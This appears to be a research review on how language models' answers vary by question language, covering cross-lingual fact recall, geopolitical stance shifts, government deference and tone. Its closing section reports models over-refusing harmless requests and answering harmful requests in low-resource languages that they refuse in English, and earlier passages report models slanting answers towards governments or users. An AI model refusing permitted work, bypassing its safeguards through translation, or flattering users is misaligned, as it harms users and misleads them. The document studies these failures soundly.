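Piratla and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. One test used facts that appear in Wikipedia in only one of the test's twelve languages. The other used MMLU questions whose text and answer options were in a random mix of languages. As they pooled more answers, the difference between answers to the original questions and answers to the other versions shrank steadily. They estimate that about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and 95% of the MMLU questions showed no lasting difference.

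Turning off the randomness would not have been an adequate control. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when Kreeda Bharti, an organisation with an article only in the Hindi Wikipedia, was established. Its answers averaged 1991.7 at the normal randomness setting, close to the correct 1992, but with the setting at zero it answered 1986 every time. A test that used one fixed answer per language would have recorded a stable disagreement between languages that largely disappears over repeated answers at the normal setting.

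The 90% figure probably overstates how similar answers in different languages are. For the Wikipedia questions, Piratla and colleagues averaged the answers from all eleven other languages before comparing them with the original, so the average could hide a persistent error in Hebrew alone. The MMLU figure describes questions that mix languages, which few people ask. Someone who asks once in Hebrew also gets a single answer, which can vary from one attempt to the next even if the average of ten would be good.

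These results do not necessarily conflict with the July baseline. A question about a founding year has one right answer, and uncertain answers can scatter around it. But when a person has two citizenships or three occupations, the model can give one with high confidence in Bulgarian and another with high confidence in Korean, and pooling more answers would not remove that difference.

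## Why can a model know a fact in one language and miss it in another?

The actor Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. This fact probably appears often in a model's German training data but rarely in its Hindi data, so to answer a Hindi question about it, the model has to use something it learned in another language. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of how well models transfer knowledge between languages. A wrong answer in Hindi could mean that the model misinterpreted the question, never learned the fact, learned it but could not retrieve it when asked in Hindi, or could not write the name in Hindi.

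### From question to answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, describe factual recall as a route through a "conceptual space" that languages share. In simplified form, the Hindi question would take these steps:

1. Reading: the model turns the Hindi tokens, including those of Brad Pitt's name, into internal representations.
2. Matching: early layers bring the Hindi name close to the pattern that stands for Brad Pitt in other languages.
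3. Retrieval: later layers combine this pattern with the request for a German dubbing actor and arrive at the pattern for Tobias Meister.
4. Output: the last layers turn that pattern into Hindi tokens.

In a real model these steps overlap, but they help to sort the evidence, because different experiments find failures at different points.

### Weak command of the language

A model cannot read a question properly if it has not learned enough of the language. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested grammar separately from factual knowledge in 101 languages. The test has 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in a single inflection, as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" do in English. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows averages for the largest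 model in each of six open-weight families.

| Text in Common Crawl (tokens) | Languages | Before post-training (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 |
| 10 million or less | 36 | 65.3 | 62.5 |

Post-training removes about 18% of the lowest group's above-chance score and 7% of the highest group's. The lowest group has the smallest drop in points, at 2.8, but its scores were also low to begin with. It includes extinct languages such as Gothic, so its average is a poor estimate for any one living language. Welsh and Gujarati are in the group above it.

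A model can understand a question without detecting a wrong verb ending, so these scores do not directly measure reading comprehension. But a model that can barely distinguish correct inflections from incorrect ones is probably weak in other parts of the language too, and may miss a fact it could give in English.

### Missing facts and facts out of reach

A model can miss a fact because it never stored it or because it doesn't retrieve it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate these cases. To test storage, they gave a model the passage that leads up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's answers on either task were right.

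To count as known, a fact had to pass the same threshold on four questions asked without the passage. Two asked about it in the original direction, such as where the band Oasis played their first gig, and two in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not recall 25–33% of them. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but were much harder to recall. With a chain of thought, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

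Part of this difference comes from the thresholds, since storage requires only one success out of two and recall requires four out of four. Calderon and colleagues also did not compare languages. Still, if rewording a question can stop a model from recalling a fact it has stored, translating the question could do the same.

*ECLeKTic* tests this with facts that are prominent in only one language. Goldman and colleagues sampled 100 articles from each of 12 Wikipedia editions, choosing articles that had at least 100 views in 2023 and no counterpart in the other 11 editions. Gemini wrote a question about each article, and people checked the questions and their translations. This left 384 questions, or 4,608 across all 12 languages. The design assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in other web text in that language, which is plausible but hard to check.

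The overall score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the source language (the one with the article) and in the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share, calculated only over the questions that the model answered correctly in the source language. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the model's accuracy in the source language.

| Model | Overall (%) | Transfer (%) | Accuracy in the source language, calculated (%) |
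|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 | 57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.8 | 23.5 | 12 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro thus failed on about a third of the facts even in the source language, and on about a third of the rest when the language changed. The second failure rate is probably slightly higher than the table shows. If the average covers all 4,608 questions, it includes those in the source language, where the transfer score is 100% by definition. Excluding them lowers the score from 65% to about 62%.

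These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but size alone may not help much. In the Qwen 2.5 series, the overall score rose with almost every increase in size, but the transfer score rose only about 7 points between the 14-billion-parameter model and the largest, which has more than five times as many parameters. The larger models had learned more facts but carried only a slightly larger share of them over to other languages.

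Gemini 2.0 Flash had stored some of the facts it failed to recall. When Goldman and colleagues told it which language the knowledge came from, its overall score rose from 34.5% to 41.4%. Adding the title of the Wikipedia article raised the score to 47.4%, but a title can give the answer away. For instance, the answer to the Brad Pitt question is Tobias Meister, and the source article is about him.

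The score rose to 94.3% when the prompt included the article text in its original language. The model could therefore read the questions, understand the foreign text and write the answers in nearly every case, so most of its failures must have come from matching or retrieval. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models two Wikipedia articles, only one of which contained the answer, and asked the same question in English and in the language of that article. The language of the question made little or no difference to five proprietary and other large models, including GPT-5.5. Three models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English, which shows that small models can miss a fact in another language even when the prompt contains it.

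### Local facts in the local language

*INCLUDE-2.0* compares models' answers to exam questions in the original language and in English, showing which language gives better access to local knowledge. Some questions, such as those on mathematics or physics, do not depend on place. Others cover facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices or little-known historical figures. The table compares accuracy on the two types.

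| Model | Independent of place, original language (%) | Independent of place, English (%) | Local sources, original language (%) | Local sources, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

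Qwen 3-32B did better in English on both types, but its English advantage was 2.0 points on local facts, compared with 7.3 on the other type. In the other four models, local facts shifted the balance 5 to 7 points towards the original language. A weak command of the original language therefore seems to favor English, while local facts seem easier to recall in the language of the text they came from.

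The same pattern appears when a model gets a regional question right in only one of the two languages. Random variation alone would put the correct answer in the original language about half the time. The actual share was 61–73% for the four frontier models (the three strongest in the table and GPT-5.4-mini) and 36–61% for the open-weight models.

Translation may explain part of the frontier models' preference. GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and people did not check all of its translations. The names of local dishes and customs are probably harder to translate than physics terms. Local knowledge should not matter on questions that are independent of place, yet Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower on them in English, which also suggests a problem with the translations.

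Other facts seem to be missing altogether. On 13.6% of the regional questions, a group of 23 models did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest share. Most likely, these facts hardly appear in the models' training data, although an error in an exam's answer key would produce the same result. The figure describes the group, so individual models may have known some of the answers.

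### Invented facts and cloned languages

Researchers cannot count how often a fact appears in each language in a commercial model's training data. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained bilingual models from scratch and added texts about each fact to the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that were not in the training data.

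For a question in language A, they estimated how much each text in A and each text in B raised accuracy:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (texts in A) + β_B × (texts in B)

transfer = 100 × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% means that a text in B is worth as much as one in A, and a score of 0% means it is worth nothing. Gaber and colleagues average the scores for the two directions. For English and Arabic, a model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%, so a hundred texts in one language were worth about one in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%. These values are approximate because accuracy does not rise linearly with the number of texts.

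English and Arabic differ in grammar, vocabulary and script, and any of these differences might explain the low scores. To rule them out, Gaber and colleagues made a copy of English. They doubled the model's list of tokens by giving every token a second number, so the same sentence could appear in either of two codes that shared no tokens but had identical grammar, word order and meanings.

| Training setup | Transfer (%) |
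|---|---|
| English and its copy, 360 million parameters | −2.6 |
| English and its copy, 7 billion parameters | −1.5 |
| Each pair of matching tokens shares 20% of its values | 8.6 |
| Each pair of matching tokens shares 50% of its values | 82.7 |
| Matching tokens start with the same values but can change separately | 78.6 |

The negative scores are noise around zero. The models learned English twice without connecting the two versions, so a fact learned in one was of no use in the other, even though the two differed only in their tokens. When matching tokens started with the same values, training made those values diverge, and some of the transfer disappeared.

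The copied language is an extreme case, since even its digits and punctuation have separate tokens. Real languages usually share some of these, as well as names and borrowed words. Separate tokens are also only part of the problem. When Gaber and colleagues replaced almost every Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, transfer rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, a large relative gain that still left most of the gap.

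### Facts removed from Persian text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used real facts instead. They took a small model (572 million parameters) trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. For one version of the model, they first deleted every sentence from the Persian data that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. If this version still chose the right answer in Persian, it had probably learned the fact in English.

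For each fact, the model chose among the right answer and four similar wrong ones. For Einstein's place of death, the choices might be Princeton and four other cities linked to him. The table shows how often each version answered correctly in Persian on the facts it got right in English.

| Version of the model | Transfer score (%) |
|---|---|
| English only, no Persian training | 27.5 |
| Persian text without the subjects | 39.9 |
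| Full Persian text | 59.7 |

The model with no Persian training scored 27.5%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing, so 27.5% is a more realistic floor. Training on Persian text that left out the subjects raised the score by about 12 points to 39.9%, and including sentences about the subjects added another 20. Some English knowledge therefore carried over, but training on Persian sentences about the subjects mattered more. The 39.9% score is based on about 258 facts, so its margin of error is roughly 6 points.

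Two controls support this reading. When Oji and colleagues deleted a similar amount of other text, Persian accuracy stayed at about 47%, so the loss came from the missing facts and not from having less text. When they put the subjects' Persian names back in neutral sentences that did not state the facts, the transfer score was 35.6%, no better than without the names. Seeing a name in Persian was therefore not enough to connect it to the English knowledge.

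Transfer scores were barely above the floor for facts about subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, and 46–51% for subjects mentioned between 100,000 and 10 million times. A model therefore needs to see a subject often in English to recall facts about it in Persian, and even then it often fails.

Oji and colleagues also report a transfer score of 41.5% for facts of worldwide interest and 25.0% for facts about Persian subjects, which are much rarer in English text. The second score is weak evidence because it is based on only about 24 facts, the 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts that the model knew in English. A score of 25.0% means that it got about six of them right.

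### Scripts and names

In *ECLeKTic*, models transferred knowledge most easily between languages with the same script. Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred every tested fact it knew in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin script, but only 23.5% of those it knew in Portuguese to Japanese. These comparisons do not separate the effect of script from the effects of other differences, such as how well the model reads each language.

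Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tried to separate them statistically. They ran five open-weight reasoning models on *ECLeKTic* and a similar test of local knowledge, MultiLoKo. Their regression estimates how each factor affects the chance of a right answer while holding the others constant. The factors include the model, the source language and the model's score on a reading test in the language of the question.

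A shared script raised the chance of a right answer by 12.1 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo. Once the regression accounted for script, asking in the source language or a related one had no significant effect, though these data don't rule out an effect within a script. A reading score 10 points higher also went with 9 to 10 more right answers per hundred questions.

These models, too, almost always reasoned in English, so the barrier remains even when a model translates the question for itself. One possible cause is that models fail to match names between languages. A model that reads the name of a Serbian monastery in Latin letters may not connect it with the Cyrillic name in its training data.

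To test this, Bandarkar and colleagues started each model's chain of thought with the main name from the question in its original language and script. In three models, this raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. The larger gain for differing scripts supports the explanation, but the effect is small. For Qwen3-235B, the gap between same-script and different-script questions shrank only from 6.6 to 4.1 points. Some of the gap may also come from how the test was translated, since a rare foreign name can have several spellings and the model may not recognise the one used.

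Liu and colleagues measured the matching of names, which they call entity alignment, more directly. They had 12 models of up to 13 billion parameters translate the names in 2,619 facts in 17 languages, for example "Francia" into "France" and "Parigi" into "Paris". They then checked whether the models answered questions about the same facts correctly in both languages of a pair.

The better a model translated the names of subjects between two languages, the more consistent its answers were across them, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model. For the names of the answers, the correlation was above 0.5. Consistency was almost always lower than the translation score for the answers, which makes sense because a model that can't produce "Paris" in a language can't give it as an answer there. Even a model that could translate both names could still answer inconsistently if it failed to retrieve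 the fact.

Such a correlation could arise simply because a model that has read more Greek will be better at both translating Greek names and answering Greek questions, even if neither skill depends on the other. But Liu and colleagues also found that adding the subject's English name to the prompt improved both accuracy and consistency, which makes it more likely that name matching plays a part.

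### Agreement lost in the last layer

A model can also lose an answer late in its calculation. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, looked for the layer where this happens. They replaced only the subject of English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" with its name in another language. After each layer, they converted the model's internal numbers into a ranking of possible next words and compared the rankings for the two versions.

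In the smaller, 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rankings grew steadily less alike for Arabic and Tamil names. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they became more alike from the middle layers on, then diverged again in the last layer. Ai and colleagues call this a bottleneck. The pattern suggests that the larger model had connected the Tamil name with the English one but lost some of this agreement when it produced a word.

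The rest of the sentence was in English, so translating the answer into Tamil cannot be the reason. The foreign name may instead have made the model more likely to answer in Tamil. The comparison covered the model's whole vocabulary, so it would count a Tamil answer as a disagreement. The models are also old and small, so the last layer of a current model may behave differently.

### Which explanation fits which results

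How often a fact appears in each language explains the Persian results and probably the questions about Ghana and Nigeria that models get wrong in every language. It cannot explain the near-zero transfer in the cloned languages, because Gaber and colleagues controlled how many texts covered each fact and included a thousand for many facts.

Separate storage explains that result better. It also fits an earlier experiment by Qi and colleagues, where a false claim about Steve Jobs's employer spread from English to Spanish but hardly to Greek. The separation can't be complete in larger models, though, because Gemini 2.0 Flash recalled more facts once it had information about which language to retrieve them from.

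The very low transfer in the experiment with invented facts is compatible with the much higher scores on *ECLeKTic*, because Gaber and colleagues measured the value of a single text, while *ECLeKTic* counts right answers. If a text in another language is worth 5.9% of a native one, 10,000 such texts are worth about 590 native ones, which may be plenty to learn the fact. The calculation is rough, but it shows how a model can share knowledge between languages inefficiently and still answer questions about famous subjects correctly in many of them. The inefficiency would affect obscure facts most, as it did in the Persian experiment.

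A shared script probably helps because of the words and names that languages have in common, not because of the letters themselves. German and Indonesian texts usually spell a foreign name such as "Brad Pitt" the same way, so a model gets the same tokens with the same meaning in both. When Gaber and colleagues rewrote Arabic in Latin letters, transfer stayed at zero. A shared script is not always enough even for languages that normally use it. In the BLOOM model that Qi and colleagues tested, English answers agreed only slightly more with Hungarian ones than with Greek ones, although Hungarian also uses the Latin script.

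Failure at output has the narrowest support. It can explain why models miss answers when they have to write a name, as in *ECLeKTic* and the tests by Liu and colleagues. But in the experiments with invented facts and Persian text, the models chose from a list of possible answers, so their low transfer must have arisen before output.

Many open-weight models do better in English even on physics and mathematics questions because their command of other languages is weak. The strongest models read the original languages of *INCLUDE-2.0* well enough to match or beat their English scores, so weak command of the language explains little about their errors. They more likely fail because they can recall a local fact in the language of its sources but not in another language.

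## When do answers differ because people and sources disagree?

When a model recalls a local fact in Bengali but not in English, its English answer is wrong. In other cases, both answers are right, or people disagree about which is right. Someone who gets different answers in two languages therefore needs to know which case applies before concluding that the model made an error.

### Four kinds of difference

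| Kind of difference | Example | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in one language | The model names Dutch as Suriname's official language in English, but Portuguese in Swahili | Reliable sources support only one answer |
| Dependence on place | The model gives 192 as the number for an ambulance in one language and 112 in another | The answers match once the question names a country |
| Dispute | The model gives more weight to Russia's claim to Crimea in one language than in another | Sources in different languages conflict, and no further fact settles the matter |
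| Tone or emphasis | The model encourages the writer of a business plan in Hindi and challenges the plan's assumptions in Russian | Both answers contain the same facts |

The first step is to repeat the question in each language, to rule out random variation. The next step is to name the country, because the language alone doesn't always determine the right answer. Someone who asks in Portuguese how to call an ambulance needs 192 in Brazil and 112 in Portugal. Location can also affect answers when the language stays the same. *When chatbots become 'answer engines'* (Mehmeti, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which researchers asked three chatbots the same three sensitive questions, in English, from six Western Balkan countries. ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek gave fairly stable answers. The Russian chatbot Alice answered in Russian in some countries and refused to answer in others.

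If the answers still differ, translating them into one language makes their factual claims easier to compare. If the claims match, the answers differ only in tone or emphasis. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) translates Turkish and Greek answers about the Aegean Islands into one language, then uses a language model to sort them by the side they take.

If the claims conflict, the last step is to check them against sources. Conflicting sources do not always mean that people disagree, because one source may be out of date or its figure may be based on a different definition. For the BBC Hindi question about Indian sailors, for example, a reader could have compared the dates and definitions behind the two figures.

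### Death tolls from airstrikes

A difference between death tolls can look like a dispute between sources even when part of it is an error. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflicts. They gave GPT-3.5 the date and place of each strike and asked how many people it had killed, 50 times in the attacker's language (Hebrew or Turkish) and 50 times in the attacked group's language (Arabic or Kurdish).

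The estimates were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, with a margin of 11 points, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with a margin of 12. The model was also more likely to deny the strike or describe a different event in the attacker's language. When asked in Turkish, for example, it often described the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave in 2021. Counting these evasive answers as zero deaths would raise the average difference to more than 50%.

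The amount of text in each language does not explain the direction of the effect. In both conflicts, the estimates were higher in the attacked group's language, even though Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew and Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish.

Steinert and Kazenwadel tested whether the model had simply repeated what each side's press reported by searching Arabic news from the day of each Israeli strike and the three days after it. The death tolls in those reports matched the conflict database, which relies largely on international media. GPT-3.5's figures in both Arabic and Hebrew were significantly higher than those in the Arabic press, so its lower Hebrew estimates were, on average, closer to the press figures. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused the strikes' death tolls with those of deadlier strikes or with cumulative totals, which are more prominent in the attacked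 group's language.

Gaps in reporting probably explain many of the evasive answers. For 49 of the 50 Turkish strikes, Steinert and Kazenwadel found no Turkish news report that gave a death toll. Their news archive did not cover Hebrew or Kurdish, so they could not compare the two sides' reporting within either conflict.

The answers also differed in emphasis. When the question was simply what had happened in a strike, the Arabic answers mentioned children being killed about six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often.

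GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT in 2022. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller test with ten strikes from each conflict, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But the test doesn't show how large the effect is in 2026 models.

### Crimea, Ukraine and US–China tensions

On disputed political questions, newer models still answer differently depending on the language. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages in September 2026. The models scored their agreement with ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine, ten times per statement. In one pair, the first statement bases a legitimate claim to Crimea on Russia's historical ties, and the second bases one on Ukraine's internationally recognized borders. The result for each language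 is a balance:

balance = average agreement with pro-Russian statements − average agreement with pro-Ukrainian statements

If a model's agreement averages 20 out of 100 for the pro-Russian statements and 80 for the pro-Ukrainian ones, its balance is −60. A model that agrees equally with everything has a balance of 0.

| Language | Balance, average of the three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
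| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin (simplified script) | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but how strongly they did so varied. Most of the 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian comes from the unusually strong leaning in Ukrainian. Chupilkin gave each country the average score of its official languages, and the mean across countries was −47.9. The Russian score is about 3 points from that mean, and the Ukrainian score is about 23 points away.

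These country scores partly match political divisions. Countries with scores closer to Russia's side tended to have more favorable public views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give less aid to Ukraine relative to their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38. Chupilkin suggests that models learn from texts in which each side promotes its own account of the war, but does not trace any answers to training data.

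A model's weak command of a language could produce part of the same pattern. Suppose a model with a balance of −60 understands only three quarters of the statements in another language and gives the rest a neutral 50. Its balance in that language would be −45, which looks like a shift towards Russia. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning score of any country, −38.3, but this is the average for its official languages, French and Sango. Since Sango scored −27.3, French must have scored about −49, close to the mean for all countries. The extreme result therefore comes from Sango, which has very little text online, and the translations were only checked automatically.

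This explanation is less convincing for the difference between Ukrainian and Russian, since both languages have plenty of text. Asking factual questions in the same languages would help separate the two causes. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) takes this approach to East Asian disputes, using both questions with verifiable answers and disputed ones. If only the answers to the disputed questions change with the language, poor comprehension is an unlikely cause.

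*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift on issues between the United States and China. All 11 models, including those built in the United States, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English. The researchers paired each statement with its reverse so that a model that agrees with everything would not appear to favor one country. Across 19,712 responses, the language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's origin or the subject of the dispute.

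*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), however, reports only marginal differences when English prompts about pairs of countries are translated into Russian, French and simplified Chinese. Differences in method may explain part of this contrast, because an agreement score can detect changes too small to alter which country a model favors. The evidence is therefore stronger for shifts in degree than for models changing sides.

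### Deference to governments

A model can favor one side without stating anything false if it leaves out facts the other side considers important. Anthropic noticed that earlier Claude models did this in countries that restrict political speech. The models' answers in the local language often stayed closer to the government's position than their English answers did, and gave less information that contradicted it.

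Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a test in which Claude models answered politically controversial questions about different countries, both in English and in a local language. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each answer's agreement with the government's position from 1 (opposed) to 10 (full agreement), with 5 meaning balanced. The published comparison covers four countries where Anthropic had already found strong deference to the government's position.

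The differences between English and the local language were much larger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 than for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the improvement to training aimed at consistent answers to controversial questions. However, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5.

The models differed when asked in Chinese whether Tibet is part of China. Sonnet 4.5 answered yes and offered more information about history, culture and tourism. Opus 4.5 set out both the Chinese government's position and the Tibetan government-in-exile's view that China occupied Tibet militarily in 1950. It also pointed out that no country formally recognizes Tibet as independent. Opus 4.6 mentioned that some Tibetans want independence or more autonomy, but left out the government-in-exile and its claim of occupation.

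The scores have some weaknesses. Opus 4.5 graded its own answers as well as those of the other models, although Anthropic's staff compared responses by hand and found that the scores generally captured the trend. The four countries were chosen with a known problem, so the results do not describe political questions in general. A score of 5 is also not always best, because a balanced answer can mislead when the evidence clearly supports or contradicts a government's claim.

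It is unclear whether the slight decline continued. The contents lists of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) have no section on deference to governments, though both include a test of political bias that could contain related results. Chupilkin's findings suggest that the training did not make all later Claude models consistent, since Sonnet 5 was among the three models whose answers about Ukraine varied by language. But that test measured support for Russia or Ukraine rather than deference to the local government.

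### Warmth in Hindi, rigor in Russian

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined differences in tone and emphasis in 309,815 real conversations. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. It included only subjective tasks, such as advice on whether to take a new job.

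For each conversation, Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in the response. Anthropic then used a statistical method to reduce these values to four axes, based on which ones tended to appear together. The table shows the languages in which Claude leaned furthest towards either end of each axis.

| Axis | Furthest towards the first end | Furthest towards the second end |
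|---|---|---|
| Warmth – rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Candor – execution | Dutch | Indonesian |
| Deference – caution | Arabic | English |
| Depth – brevity | English | Arabic |

Warmth here includes humor, polite language and praise for the user's ideas, and rigor includes questioning assumptions and asking for evidence. Candor means being open about uncertainty or mistakes, and execution means giving a polished, confident result. The first two axes varied most between languages.

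These results don't measure accuracy, because the tasks had no single right answer and Anthropic did not check the responses against known facts. A response could count as rigorous for correcting a detail even if the correction was wrong. Greater rigor in Russian might help users notice mistakes in their plans, but the study did not test this.

People also asked different questions in each language, so Anthropic adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after this adjustment. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and may recognize warmth more readily in some languages than in others. Anthropic tested the labels on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but does not rule out some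 remaining bias.

A test with the same questions in each language found small shifts. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots a 60-statement personality questionnaire in English and Mandarin, 30 times in each language. GPT-4o's score for open-mindedness was 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin. But a questionnaire measures a model's descriptions of itself, which may differ from its responses to someone's business plan.

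### Should a model answer alike in every language?

The argument for uniform answers starts with facts that do not depend on the language of the question, such as the number of people killed in an airstrike or the list of countries that recognize a border. Most users see the answer in only one language, so they are unlikely to notice a difference. Chupilkin warns that they may mistake the answer for an independent assessment without knowing which perspectives shaped it. Steinert and Kazenwadel add that conflicting answers could deepen divisions between groups that speak different languages and are already at war. Anthropic applies this argument to controversial political questions in its targeted training.

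One reason to adapt answers to local users is that their needs differ. A single ambulance number would be useless in many countries, and a tone that seems helpful in one language may seem rude in another. Anthropic says it does not yet know how much of the variation in its July study is desirable, partly because languages have different conversational norms. Making answers uniform could make the English answer the standard for everyone, which could spread American assumptions. It could also lose local knowledge, because the strongest models recall many local facts better in the local language.

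Fitting answers to the user's language and giving the same answer in every language both have drawbacks. Language is a poor guide to where people live or what they believe. Many Russian speakers live outside Russia or reject its government's position, and an answer fitted to their language could give them that position anyway. A uniform answer to a disputed question requires someone to decide what it should contain, and giving two sides equal space can distort an issue where the evidence is clear.

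Neither of the two positions justifies naming the wrong official language of Suriname when answering in Swahili, or requires a model to give an American emergency number to someone in Brazil. Both allow a model to state the same facts about a place in every language while adapting its tone and examples. On disputed matters, both also allow it to set out each side's claim and say who makes it, as Opus 4.5 did for Tibet.

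People still disagree about how much a model may vary the facts it includes from one language to another. Sonnet 4.5's short answer about Tibet followed the Chinese government's position but contained no straightforward falsehood, so a rule against false statements would not have changed it. Making such answers consistent means deciding which facts a short reply must include in every language, even when many of its readers would consider them irrelevant or offensive.

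## Is safety behavior weaker outside English?

Safety training has focused mainly on English, so models may refuse harmful requests less reliably in other languages. In 2023 tests, models answered harmful requests in low-resource languages but refused the same requests in English, according to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026).

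Safety behavior in small open-weight models is still much weaker outside English. In a government-led test of two other open-weight models, it was only slightly weaker. The few results for the strongest proprietary models show hardly any difference, but they do not cover low-resource languages.

### Four outcomes to count separately

Safe behavior takes different forms depending on what the user asks.

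| The user | Good response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| asks how to make a weapon | Refuses | Gives a harmful answer |
| asks for the capital of Kerala | Answers | Declines (over-refusal) |
| asks whether garlic can cure cancer | Says that it cannot | Gives dangerous advice or declines to help |
| claims that a dangerous treatment works and expects agreement | Corrects the claim | Agrees (sycophancy) |

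Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is true. Refusing is the best response only to the first message. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, but the person asking about cancer would not get the correction they need. Safe advice also depends on accuracy, which was poor in *HealMed*'s Zulu answers.

A single "safe" percentage may not show which outcome changed. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into four groups. The table shows three models with almost the same share of safe answers.

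| Model | Safe (%) | Unsafe (%) | Refusal (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| Cohere Command A | 59.2 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 |

GPT-4o Mini gave about eight times as many unsafe answers as Claude Sonnet 4, which refused more often. The refusal column combines refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, so it does not show whether refusals were appropriate. GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to label an appropriate refusal as "safe", so the first column also contains some refusals.

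A model update can also improve one outcome while worsening another. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more harmless ones.

### A joint test in ten languages

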